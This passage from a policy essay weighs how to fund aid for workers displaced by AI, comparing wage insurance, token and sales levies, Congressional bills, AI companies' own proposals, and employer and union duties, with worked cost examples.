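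Uncertainty is also a reason to set up the insurance early, since it needs to be in place before workers are displaced. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that doubt about the pace and scale of displacement does not justify waiting. Litan estimates the cost of one such scheme in a Brookings Institution article, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

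Full public cover would make firms careless about dismissals, which is why Blanchard and Tirole wanted the dismissing firm to pay for the benefits. Insurers usually address this problem by leaving the policyholder with part of the cost. A public fund can do the same by charging the dismissing firm a share of the benefits, as American unemployment insurance does imperfectly. The fund would cover the rest, including benefits for workers whose firms have gone bankrupt.

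Rajan adds that involving employers is useful even if the public pays, because they know best what new work their staff could learn. An insurer can see that a claims handler who is good with angry customers might do well in its fraud department, while a public retraining office could take months to find that out.

### Three ways to lose sixty jobs

The insurer with 300 claims handlers would dismiss 60 of them if it bought the software. It would also dismiss 60 if it bought nothing but lost a fifth of its customers to a rival, or if it kept its market share but a fifth of its customers no longer wanted pet insurance. The rival would gain customers in the second case, and the shops where former customers now spend their money would gain sales in the third, but neither would have dismissed anyone.

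| Argument | The insurer buys software | A rival takes its customers | Customers' tastes change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the gains | The insurer pays, while it keeps the savings | The rival and its customers pay | The people who changed their minds would have to pay |
| Ignored cost: lost spending | The insurer pays | The rival pays if it does the work with fewer people | Nobody pays if the money goes to businesses that employ as many people |
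| Ignored cost: unemployment benefits | The insurer pays | The insurer pays | The insurer pays |
| Long service | The insurer pays | The insurer pays, if it can | The insurer pays, if it can |
| Insurance | The public pays | The public pays | The public pays |

The gain-sharing argument is weakest here. All three premises seem to cover people who give up pet insurance, yet hardly anyone thinks they owe compensation. Defenders could add that a firm that chooses to dismiss people owes more than a customer who stops buying. That would also excuse the rival, which chose only to compete. Gain-sharing would then apply only to the adopting firm, and its handlers would have a claim that equally blameless handlers at the firm next door would not.

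Every row except the first two has the same answer in all three cases. If the aim is to honour long service or to insure people, displacement by technology deserves no special treatment. Under either aim, a programme that gives more to workers displaced by software than to those displaced by competition repeats the unfairness that critics found in trade aid.

There are better reasons to treat technology differently when deciding who should pay. A firm that automates can pay out of what it saves, while a firm that has lost its customers may be close to bankruptcy. Ordinary competition also tends to move work from one employer to another, so some of the 60 handlers might find jobs at the rival, whereas software reduces the number of handlers anyone needs. And a technology that spreads through many occupations at once could leave displaced workers with fewer places to go, which is when Mill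 thought legislators should step in. These are all differences of degree. A rival that wins customers by settling claims with software reduces the total number of handlers just as much, although it never dismisses anyone.

A charge limited to dismissals caused by technology would not apply to that rival. It would make automation more expensive for the established insurer and help the newcomer take its customers, leading to the same 60 dismissals later, for which nobody would pay. Falk and Tsoukalas's tax avoids this in theory because it falls on automated work rather than on dismissals, so the newcomer would pay too. The government would have to know how much work each firm had automated, which Falk and Tsoukalas think it could estimate from purchasing and payroll records.

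A tax on automation might only need to be temporary. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, found that the best robot tax starts above zero and falls to zero as workers who chose their occupations before robots were introduced retire. Young people can take automation into account when choosing an occupation, though this is hard if nobody knows which occupations AI will affect.

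### Which arguments reach the technology maker

Claims based on long service apply only to the employer. The handler never worked for the software's maker, turned down another job because of it or received promises from it.

The gain-sharing argument can also apply to the maker of the technology, and may apply to it before the employer. Suppose an insurer replaces a claims handler paid $60,000 a year with software that it buys for $50,000 a year and that costs the maker $5,000 a year to run. The insurer gains $10,000 a year and the maker $45,000, more than four-fifths of the total. The maker still has to recover its development costs, however, and if competing makers cut the price to $10,000, most of the gain passes to the insurer and then to its customers. The argument is therefore strong against a maker with little competition but weak against one that sells near cost.

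Under the argument from ignored costs, it doesn't matter whether the government collects the tax from the insurer or from the maker. A tax of $10,800 on each automated job would raise the cost of automating by about the same amount either way, because the maker would add it to the price. Collecting it from the maker may be easier, because firms increasingly rent AI by the amount they use, as Banerjee and Wang note, and the maker already meters that use. But metered use doesn't show whether the software replaces a handler or helps one, and only replacement causes the loss that the tax is meant to cover.

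Rajan's case for charging AI use avoids that difficulty because it rests on how taxes treat people and machines. An American employer pays social security contributions for a worker but not for software. Including the Medicare tax, these contributions come to $4,590 on a claims handler's $60,000 salary. An insurer would therefore save money by switching to software that cost $62,000, even though the software would use $2,000 more in resources than the handler's work. A charge on AI could cancel that advantage even if no handler lost a job.

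Under the insurance argument, an AI maker owes what any other taxpayer owes. One reason to ask for more is that AI might cut wages in many occupations at once. Ordinary insurance works because people who have no fire this year pay for those who do, but widespread wage cuts would shrink payroll contributions just as claims rose. The makers' profits would probably be growing at the same time, so a fund that drew partly on them would be better able to pay out when workers most needed it.

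## Proposals to charge AI companies for displacement

Several members of the U.S. Congress have proposed funds of this kind, paid for at least partly by AI companies. None of their bills had become law by early December 2026. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), published in October, sorts a much longer list of ideas by who would pay. Ten would charge data centres and ten AI companies or their products, but only four would charge employers for replacing workers.

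Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University research centre, also explains that existing taxes collect so little because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't yet make a profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Most of the new proposals therefore tax something other than profit, such as sales, electricity use or shares.

### A tax on tokens

AI models process text in tokens, each often a word or part of one, and developers usually charge business customers by the token. On 6 August 2026, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044) in the U.S. House of Representatives with two other Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. Ro Khanna, also a Democrat, joined them two weeks later. The bill went to two House committees and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

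*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill under which a company would owe each year the larger of 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services, including some deals with affiliated companies. According to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the bill tracker Policy Risk, the token value is the fair market value of the tokens the company processes, which would seem to include those it gives away.

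Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of AI services a year, but its models process tokens worth $20 billion because millions of people use them for free. Three percent of its sales is $300 million and 2 percent of the tokens' value is $400 million, so it owes the larger amount, $400 million. The token calculation raises a company's bill only when its tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI sales.

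The tax would apply from the start, whether or not there is mass unemployment. Its rates would stay at their starting level while unemployment is at or below 5 percent, then increase as unemployment rises above that. The bill uses a slightly broader measure of unemployment than the usual rate. It also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them.

This trigger removes the need to determine what caused each job loss, but it would raise the tax on AI companies in a recession caused by an oil shock. Conversely, if displaced claims handlers quickly took jobs at three-quarters of their old pay, as AT&T's operators often moved into lower-paid work, unemployment might barely change and the tax would not rise.

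The revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. The agency would award grants to states, cities, tribes, unions, colleges and non-profits to hire people for work such as building homes and caring for children or the elderly. The jobs must provide at least 30 hours a week, health insurance and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for existing federal training programmes. A displaced handler would get no compensation for lost wages, and would benefit only by taking one of these jobs or training courses.

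At a rate of 3 percent, the fund would need $2 million in taxed sales a year to pay for one public job costing $60,000 a year. If the software that replaces a handler costs $50,000 a year, the tax on software replacing 40 handlers would pay for one such job. Funding one job for every ten handlers replaced would require a rate of 12 percent. The tax would also apply to AI that replaces nobody, so the fund might pay for more jobs than this, but its size would depend on how much AI people buy and only loosely on how many jobs disappear.

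### Measuring, avoiding and passing on the tax

Different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so a flat charge per token would tax identical letters differently depending on the model that processed them. Developers could also reduce the tax by using longer tokens. Casar's bill avoids these problems by taxing the tokens' value. Casar argues in The American Prospect that the companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers, but officials would still have to estimate a price for tokens that a company gives away or uses itself.

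Open-weight models are a harder problem because their developers publish the files needed to run them, so the insurer could run one on its own computers without buying any tokens. For these models, the bill would charge the company using the model if it does so to reduce workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). This brings back the question of how many jobs the model eliminated, which the unemployment trigger avoids. The insurer lost customers and adopted software in the same quarter, so it could again argue over whether the number was 48, 60 or none.

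Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that taxes on data centres' electricity may push companies to move their computing abroad. Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, so companies could also avoid it by moving their computing to another state. A tax on sales is harder to avoid by moving because the insurer and its customers stay where they are, although it might be hard to collect from a foreign developer with no American office.

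Developers would probably add much of the tax to their prices. Software that cost the insurer $50,000 a year would cost at most $51,500 with a 3 percent tax, still well below a handler's $60,000 salary. The tax would save a handler's job only if the software cost between about $58,250 and $60,000 before tax, so it would slow adoption very little and protect few jobs.

Casar also wants the tax to offset the advantage software has because employers pay no payroll contributions on it. The $1,500 tax would close about a third of the $4,590 gap on a handler's salary. Closing the whole gap would take a rate of about 9 percent on software costing $50,000. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would be willing to pay 10 percent.

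Bill Gates and executives at the investment firm Bridgewater have made a similar case for taxing tokens. According to the labour law blog OnLabor, they argue partly that firms can deduct the cost of AI from their taxable income. But firms can deduct wages too, so for an insurer that rents software by the month, the main difference is that it owes payroll contributions on wages but not on software.

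### Taxes on data centres, revenue and shares

| Proposal | What it would charge | What the money would pay for | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar's token tax | AI companies' tokens or sales | Public jobs and some training | Introduced in the House, August 2026 |
| Sanders's wealth fund | Half of large AI companies' stock, once | Dividends to the public, education, health care and housing | Introduced in the Senate, June 2026 |
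| Wyden's data centre package | Data centre operators | Partly aid for displaced workers | Draft published, October 2026 |
| Kelly's trust fund | Companies that gain most from AI | Workers, jobseekers and communities | Introduced in the Senate, September 2026 |
| Schatz's excise tax | AI companies' revenue | State and local jobs for people who have lost theirs | Draft reported, March 2026 |

The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes a plan by Ron Wyden, the committee's senior Democrat, to put an excise tax on data centre operators. They would also lose research credits, tax relief for building in poor areas and the right to write off equipment early. A data centre that trains a weather model would be taxed in the same way as one that runs claims software, so the link with displacement is weaker than in the token tax.

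A bill from Sen. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, would create a federal trust fund paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). Sen. Brian Schatz of Hawaii planned a graduated tax on AI companies' revenue, which they could not deduct from their other taxes. A second Schatz bill would trigger an automatic federal response if unemployment stayed above 5.5 percent for two quarters, according to Kumaresan's *AI Tax Coming* (2026).

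Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants the public to own part of the AI industry. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI, including data centres and advanced robotics as well as AI models, according to Thomson Reuters. Companies would pay a one-time 50 percent tax in stock. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine that opposes the plan, says the Treasury would get a 50 percent stake through newly issued shares. A founder who owned 10 percent of a company would then own 5 percent.

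Unlike a tax on profits, a shareholding can be worth a great deal before a company makes a profit. It would gain value if AI replaced many workers and the developers kept the savings, so the fund would tend to grow when workers needed it. Nobody would have to prove what caused each job loss. But if competition drove AI prices close to cost, jobs might disappear without making the shares valuable. The government would also have a financial interest in companies it is supposed to regulate, and might hesitate to adopt a safety rule that would reduce the fund's value.

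The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, according to *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026). The same is probably true of the other Democratic tax proposals. But Faivre and Cen point out that a future majority could pass an AI tax through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate rather than the 60 votes that most other bills need in practice.

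### The case against a special tax

Some critics doubt there will be much displacement to pay for. A U.S. Senate bill, S. 4476, would have Congress declare that AI's most immediate effects are on tasks, skills and ways of working, and that whole occupations are not disappearing. The evidence so far gives this view some support. Unemployment was 4.3 percent when Anthropic and OpenAI published their proposals in June 2026, only 1 percent of laid-off workers in Gallup's polling named AI as the main reason, and Swedish data showed no shift in office staff dismissals towards the occupations most exposed to AI.

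If these critics are right, a token tax would mostly fall on people AI helps. A nurse who uses it to write up notes would pay the same rate as the insurer that dismissed its claims handlers. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports Casar's bill, says the tax will raise little money if AI doesn't replace millions of workers. But the tax falls on sales, which could be very large even if AI replaced nobody.

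Other critics accept that jobs may disappear but want the tax system to treat AI like any other purchase. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation that drafts model laws for state legislators, has written an Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act. It would bar states from adopting taxes that unfairly disadvantage AI, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias*. The act's supporters see AI as the start of a new industrial revolution and think states should not stifle it.

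Economic theory offers a stronger argument for neutrality. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what people consume and earn but not the goods firms use in production. A tax on one input makes firms choose more expensive methods, which leaves less output to share. On this view, the insurer should buy the software if it does the work more cheaply, and the government should tax the resulting profits and use the money to help the handler.

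The conditions are demanding because they assume that the government can tax everything else well. Payroll contributions on a handler's wages already favour the software, so a small AI tax might bring firms' choices closer to what theory recommends. Cutting payroll contributions would do the same without a new tax, but the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

ITEP, a left-leaning tax research institute, proposes reforms that would tax AI wealth without singling out AI. An investor whose AI shares rise by $1 million owes no tax on that gain until selling them. Taxing investment gains more fully would reach people who profit from AI through any company, including shareholders of an insurer that replaces workers with AI. Lawmakers would also not have to define a token, as they would for a tax on tokens. However, the reforms would not discourage the insurer from dismissing workers.

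### Charging employers, or paying them to keep staff

Ramzanali's four charges on employers are a robot tax, equal tax treatment of labour and capital, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. All four would fall on the firm that adopts the technology. Mississippi's proposed tax on each job lost to AI was the most direct version. South Korea's "robot tax" of 2017, often cited as the world's first, only reduced a tax credit for buying automation equipment.

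Voters may prefer charging employers. Ramzanali cites a June 2026 poll in which 69 percent of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI and using the money to help workers. The poll was done for Working Families Power, which campaigns for such policies. The tax it described would fall on employers, whereas most of the money in the congressional bills would come from AI developers or data centres.

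Politicians have found it easier to offer employers money than to charge AI companies. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed a tax credit for 30 percent of the cost of training workers in AI skills, up to $2,500 per employee a year, which an employer would reach by spending about $8,300. Dutch and English experience with training subsidies suggests that many claims would be for courses that firms would have paid for anyway.

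A retention credit would go further, paying employers that keep workers when they adopt AI. Suppose the insurer could move a handler to its fraud department, where the work is worth $45,000 a year, but must keep paying $60,000. The credit would have to be at least $15,000 a year to cover the difference. A $15,000 annual tax on dismissing the handler would give the insurer the same incentive, but at its own expense instead of the public's.

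The credit also needs a rule to stop the insurer from claiming it for handlers it never meant to dismiss. Anthropic (2026) supports credits lasting several years but would limit them to workers whom firms move into substantially different roles. It acknowledges that such subsidies can keep unproductive firms going and attract fraud. An employer could also rename a job to collect the money.

### Insurance paid for by the public

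In October 2026 Wyden and three other Democratic senators proposed rebuilding unemployment insurance, which already covers people regardless of why they lost their jobs. Their bill would set national minimum benefits, add an allowance for people the current system excludes, such as gig workers, and pay "Transition Wages" to workers displaced by AI who go back to education or training. If unemployment rose sharply, benefits would last 52 weeks, twice the usual 26 (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, 2026).

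For a claims handler in California, that would raise the state's maximum total payment from $11,700 to $23,400 at the current weekly limit, before any increase from the new national standards.

Litan, whose transition insurance plan appeared the same month, has argued for public insurance for decades. In 2001 he and the economist Lori Kletzer proposed wage insurance for displaced workers, whatever the cause of their job loss. It would have paid half the gap between old and new wages for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 a year. A handler whose pay fell from $60,000 to $45,000 would receive up to $15,000 over two years, compared with $10,000 under the trade programme.

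The 2001 terms would be fairly cheap today if displacement stayed at its recent level. Roughly 1.1 million longer-serving workers are displaced each year. If two-thirds of them find work, and half of those earn less than before, about 370,000 a year would qualify. At $15,000 each, the cost would be about $5.5 billion a year. A 3 percent tax on AI sales would cover that only if sales exceeded $180 billion a year.

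Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a smaller scheme, Automation Adjustment Assistance, which the economists Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning modelled on aid for workers displaced by trade. They suggest starting at about $700 million a year and adjusting the sum as AI displaces more or fewer people. If each worker cost as much as under trade aid, roughly $36,000 in training and income support, that would help about 19,000 people a year. Taxpayers would fund the scheme in ordinary times, but if it had to grow, a tax on the AI revenue of the most valuable companies could cover part of the increase.

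The five-part package from Equitable Growth would also start now, without waiting for unemployment to reach a threshold.

### What Anthropic supports, and when

Some frontier AI developers have said that the gains from AI should be widely shared, and Anthropic has published the most detailed proposals. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (10 June 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended wage insurance, tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs, and training grants. He wrote that governments could finance a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour.

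Fortune ran the news under the headline that Anthropic had "just proposed taxing itself". The company's framework, published the same day, is more cautious. It sorts policies by the unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | Main policies Anthropic supports | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, retention credits, training grants | Mostly the government |
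| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment insurance, payments for people who have exhausted it, rules to slow displacement | Mostly the government, with duties on firms |
| Above historical peaks | Income support for much of the workforce | Possibly new taxes, including levies on AI use |

Anthropic lists levies on tokens, computing power or AI revenue only as options for the worst case, for which it says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies." Casar's tax would start at 5 percent unemployment or less. Under Anthropic's plan, there would be no special charge on the software that replaced the claims handler during an ordinary recession, and the public would pay for the handler's wage insurance.

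One reasonable argument for waiting is that an early tax might slow useful products before anyone knows whether they destroy jobs. Waiting would also cost Anthropic the least. The company had said in October 2025 that token and compute taxes "deserve serious study" even though they would reduce its revenue, so it has not ruled them out.

Anthropic wants Congress to extend the investment accounts that the government now opens for newborn children, and to let them hold shares in AI companies. The accounts would be the main way for ordinary people to share in AI's gains early on. Anthropic concedes that they would not help people who lose their jobs soon. An account that starts with $1,000 and grows by 7 percent a year holds about $2,000 after ten years.

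### Money promised and duties accepted

Anthropic committed $350 million alongside its framework. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* divides this into $200 million for research on economic policies and $150 million for a fellowship programme for people early in their careers. Neither sum compensates displaced workers, though the research may show which forms of aid work, and pilot schemes could reach some displaced workers.

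The company also says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" and would help fund the policies it recommends, including some that private firms don't usually finance. It names no rate, sum or date, so a displaced worker could not enforce the offer. Amodei also argued in January that employers should find new roles for staff whose work AI disrupts, and that rich companies might one day keep paying people whose work no longer had economic value. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering options for its own employees, who are a tiny share of the people its products might displace.

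OpenAI has proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. In 2021 its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a similar American Equity Fund, which would collect 2.5 percent of large companies' market value each year in shares, along with a tax on land. If companies paid in new shares and the fund sold none, the fund would take about 28 years to reach the 50 percent stake that Sanders wants at once. Altman met Sanders in 2026 to discuss public ownership, according to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered when Fortune asked whether they supported the tax and ownership bills.

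Sanders's bill overstates the companies' support. The text published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says that Anthropic "has proposed" a sovereign wealth fund, but it quotes Anthropic's October 2025 list of other people's ideas, which the company said were not necessarily its own positions. The bill also cites Elon Musk, who founded xAI, as a supporter of a "universal high income", but Musk wants the federal government to issue the payments and has not offered to fund them.

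Technology companies have made larger promises about training. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030, and Microsoft pledged more than $4 billion over five years in cash, technology and services for schools and non-profits. These programmes may help some displaced people, but they also create customers for the companies' products, and workers who lose their jobs to AI have no right to a place in them.

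Amodei says that AI companies should cover the electricity price increases their data centres cause, and that Anthropic has already pledged to do so. A power company can estimate these increases and identify the households it bills. Anthropic has made no comparable promise about lost wages, which are harder to trace to one developer and could cost it far more.

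## Which of these duties could apply to an AI developer

How easily anyone can connect a lost job with an AI developer depends on how the developer's product reached the workplace. Four cases cover most of the possibilities:

- **Own staff:** A developer lays off its own employees. xAI did this in September 2025, when it dismissed about 500 people who had been preparing training data.
- **Call centre:** A bank buys a developer's AI agent to answer customers' calls and dismisses 200 call-centre staff.
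- **Contract review:** A developer sells companies a finished service that checks contracts. A firm of human reviewers, which never dealt with the developer, loses its clients and dismisses 60 people.
- **Downloaded model:** An insurer downloads a model that a foreign company has published, runs it on its own computers and dismisses its claims handlers.

An AI developer can supply a firm and later compete with it. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, cites a Forbes report that Anthropic supplied AI models to Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, and then began selling a legal product in the same market. According to the report, Spellbook then moved much of its spending on AI models to OpenAI.

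The table shows who would have to act or pay in each case.

| Duty | Own staff | Call centre | Contract review | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, severance, layoff tax, limits on dismissal | Developer | Bank | The firm that lost its clients | Insurer |
| Union guarantees | Developer, if its staff have a union | Bank, if its staff have a union | The firm, which has little left to offer | Insurer, if its staff have a union |
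| Payroll levy for training or job transition | All employers | All employers | All employers | All employers |
| Levy on AI sales | Developers | Developers | Developers | Nobody, unless another company sells access to the model |
| Government adjustment aid | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |

### Duties that stop at the employer

A developer that dismisses its own staff owes them notice and any severance the law requires, like any other employer. These duties help few of the people AI displaces, because developers employ few people relative to their sales. Suppose a developer has annual sales of $68 billion and 10,000 staff who earn an average of $500,000. A contribution at the Swedish rate of 0.40 percent of payroll would cost it $20 million a year, while a contribution of 1 percent of sales would cost it $680 million.

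In the call-centre case, the developer knows that the bank has bought an agent and roughly how much the agent is used. It doesn't know who the bank's staff are, whether the bank will dismiss them or move them to other work, or when they will leave. It may know even less if the bank buys through Amazon's or Google's cloud platform. In the contract-review case, the developer knows which clients it has won but not necessarily who did the work before. The publisher of a downloaded model may not even know that the insurer is using it. None of these companies has enough information to notify the right workers.

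A government could instead require developers to report large sales to the labour department. According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and together they accounted for 74 percent of its revenue, so a modest number of reports would cover most sales. The reports would not show how many jobs would be lost, but an official who saw that the bank had bought an agent able to answer two million calls a year could ask the bank about its plans.

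Severance depends on each worker's pay and length of service, which only the employer has on file. A law could make the developer refund part of what the bank pays, but the bank would then gain by blaming the agent for every dismissal. Severance from the employer is least reliable in the contract-review case, where the reviewers' firm owes it even though the firm adopted no technology and has just lost its income.

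Limits on dismissal cannot apply to the developer either, since only the employer can give a job back. The Chinese courts that protected Liu and Zhou examined their employers' own decisions to adopt AI. The reviewers' firm made no such decision, so a court that followed the same reasoning would find only that the firm had lost its clients.

Under British regulations from 2006, a supplier might become the employer. When a business hands a service to a contractor, the staff who provide it normally move to the contractor and keep their pay and length of service. If the bank hired a developer to run its telephone service and a tribunal applied the regulations, the 200 staff would become the developer's employees, and the developer would owe their redundancy pay. The developer could argue that it had only sold software, or that automated calls are not the same activity. Ministers wrote the regulations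 with contractors who use people in mind, so the outcome is hard to predict. The bank and the developer could agree in their contract which of them would pay.

### Why most exposed workers could not bargain for a fund

The musicians' union could bargain for a royalty because record companies needed its members. The bank's call-centre staff have nothing the developer needs. If they strike, they stop work for the bank, which gives the bank another reason to switch to the agent.

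American law also limits the pressure the call-centre staff could put on the developer. The Taft-Hartley Act, which closed the musicians' first fund, generally bars a union in a dispute with one company from picketing others to make them stop dealing with it. The staff could not lawfully picket a hospital to make it drop the same developer. Since 1959 the law has also barred most contracts in which an employer promises a union not to deal with another company, so the bank probably could not promise to buy only from developers that pay into a fund for displaced workers.

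The union can bargain with the bank over work its members already do. It could ask the bank to pay $1 into a fund for every call the agent answers, much as mine owners paid a royalty on each ton of coal. Two million calls a year would bring in $2 million, or $10,000 for each of the 200 workers. The union would have to win this while the bank still needed people to answer calls, and the bank would pay, not the developer. The reviewers in the contract-review case could not use this method, because their firm has no automated work to charge a royalty on.

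### Workers whose output trained the models

Writers, artists and programmers have a claim that call-centre staff seem to lack, because developers used their work to build the models. This resembles Petrillo's complaint that musicians had made the machine that destroyed them. But the musicians' bargaining power came from the recordings they had not yet made, since existing records could still be played during the strike.

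Developers already hold copies of most of the work they have trained on, and withdrawing one author's novel would not noticeably change a model. Faivre and Cen note that Meta's Llama 3 learned from 15 trillion tokens. A novel of 150,000 tokens is one hundred-millionth of that. A strike would need a large share of all authors to have an effect. Freelance writers who jointly refused to license their work could also break antitrust law, a risk that unionized employees generally don't face.

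Copyright might give authors a right to payment without a strike, but American courts have not clearly granted one. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge held that training on copyrighted books was fair use, which requires no permission or payment. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle claims about pirated copies it had kept. That money goes to the rights holders, including publishers, whether or not an author has lost income to AI.

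Even where creators have bargaining power, paying them for their data may not protect their jobs. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, such as a stock-photo site, that sells both creators' work and images from an AI trained on that work. Creators have bargaining power in this model because they take their data with them if they leave, and the AI would earn nothing without creators' data.

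Suppose a photographer needs $1,200 a year to stay on a platform that gives her 30 percent of her sales. If the platform pays nothing for training data, it must keep photographs cheap enough for her to sell $4,000 worth, or she will leave. If the law requires it to share its AI revenue and her share comes to $1,200, she will stay even if she sells no photographs. The platform can then raise the price of photographs and steer her customers to the AI. In the model, this change pushes the lower-quality creator out of the market completely, although the AI is no better or cheaper than before.

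Both creators still earn more with compensation than without it, but consumers are worse off. Paying for data is therefore a reasonable way to give creators income but a poor way to keep them in their trade. The model fits a general-purpose developer less well, because it can usually train without any particular creator's work and may already have copies of it.

The people who write and grade new training examples are more like the session players, because developers keep needing new material. But many are contractors scattered across countries, and xAI was able to dismiss 500 at once. Actors and screenwriters have stronger unions and have won notice of training deals, though not a guaranteed share of the money.

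Call-centre staff may have helped to train their replacement too, if the bank supplied recordings of their calls. The bank normally controls those recordings, so it would receive any payment for them. A union could ask for a share, as the film unions may, but only while its members still work there.

### What a levy on sales would pay for

A levy on AI sales is owed by the seller to the government, which could calculate it from the seller's accounts without knowing who lost a job. About 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage charges, which Sacra reports separately from subscriptions. The levy would apply to both the bank's agent and the contract-review service, and the money could go to the reviewers even though their firm had no dealings with the developer.

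The levy on a particular sale would be only weakly linked to the losses from that sale. If the bank paid $4 million a year for the agent, a 1 percent levy would raise $40,000, enough to give four of the 200 dismissed workers $10,000 each in wage insurance. The levy would work only if it also applied to the many sales that displace nobody.

One percent was the normal ceiling in the coal and steel treaty. A calculation for a leading developer at that rate needs several assumptions:

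- **Revenue:** Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Four such quarters make $68 billion.
- **Benefit:** Wage insurance pays half the lost wages for two years, up to $10,000, as under the American trade programme.
- **Workers:** 100,000 people move from jobs at $60,000 to jobs at $45,000, and all of them claim the full amount.
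- **Other costs:** Administration costs nothing, and the government collects no extra tax from people who return to work sooner.

The 1 percent levy on $68 billion would raise $680 million a year. The insurance would cost $10,000 for each of 100,000 workers, or $1 billion in total, with $750 million due in the first year and $250 million in the second. One year's levy would cover 68 percent of that cost, enough for 68,000 workers. If another 100,000 people qualified every year, the fund would need $1 billion a year, which would require a levy of about 1.5 percent.

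| Assumption changed | Levy for one year | Cost of insurance | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $680 million | $1 billion | 68 percent |
| Revenue is that of the year to September 2026, $35.3 billion | $353 million | $1 billion | 35 percent |
| Revenue is $80 billion, Sacra's estimate of the annual rate in October | $800 million | $1 billion | 80 percent |
| The country collecting the levy accounts for only half of sales | $340 million | $1 billion | 34 percent |
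| The $10,000 limit does not apply | $680 million | $1.5 billion | 45 percent |
| Only a third of the workers claim | $680 million | $333 million | 204 percent |

The last row uses the earlier assumption that two-thirds of displaced workers find jobs and half of those earn less than before. The true cost may also be lower than the table shows, because wage insurance may pay for itself, as Hyman and colleagues calculated for workers around 50. The think tank Third Way would limit its proposed wage insurance for people displaced by AI to those over a certain age. An age limit would lower the cost further but exclude most of the young staff in a typical call centre.

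A single developer could therefore pay for a useful benefit for tens of thousands of people with a levy of about $170 million a quarter, a rate most of its customers would barely notice. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, more than three times as much. A tax on operating profit would have raised money in the second quarter, when the company made $974 million, but nothing in the third, when it lost $567 million.

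Sales are a less steady base for the levy than they appear from these figures. The same levy on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion would have raised only $46 million, and sales that grow fifteenfold in a year could also shrink quickly. A fund that has promised two years of payments would therefore need a reserve.

Falling prices are a bigger problem. If competition cut the price of the bank's agent from $4 million to $400,000, the levy on it would fall from $40,000 to $4,000, but the 200 jobs would still be gone. The miners' royalty avoided this because it was a fixed sum per ton, but a fixed sum per token would soon be far too high. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, cites an estimate that token prices have fallen about two-hundredfold a year. At that rate, a fixed charge that started at 1 percent of the price would be twice the price a year later. A government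 that wanted steady revenue would have to raise the percentage as prices fell.

### Statutes, permits, contracts and pledges

Only a statute binds every seller, including those that would rather not pay. Besides a levy rate, such a law needs enforcement powers like those in the coal and steel treaty (English text published by CVCE, 1997). The High Authority could demand the information it needed from producers, check it, and fine a company up to 1 percent of its annual turnover for evading this duty or giving false information. For a developer with sales of $68 billion, the maximum fine would be $680 million, as much as a year's levy.

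Under the treaty, the High Authority also had to avoid "cumulative taxation" as far as possible, because steelmakers buy coal on which the levy has already been paid. A levy on AI would have the same problem. If a software company buys $60 of model use and sells a $100 service built on it, a 1 percent levy on both sales collects $1.60. If the software company can deduct the levy its supplier paid, the total is $1.

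American states would have less freedom than Congress to tax AI developers. Since 2018 they have been able to make sellers in other states collect sales tax, so a developer could owe tax in Ohio without having an office there. But a federal law bars states from imposing discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. A developer could argue that a state may not tax contract review by an AI unless it also taxes the same work done by people.

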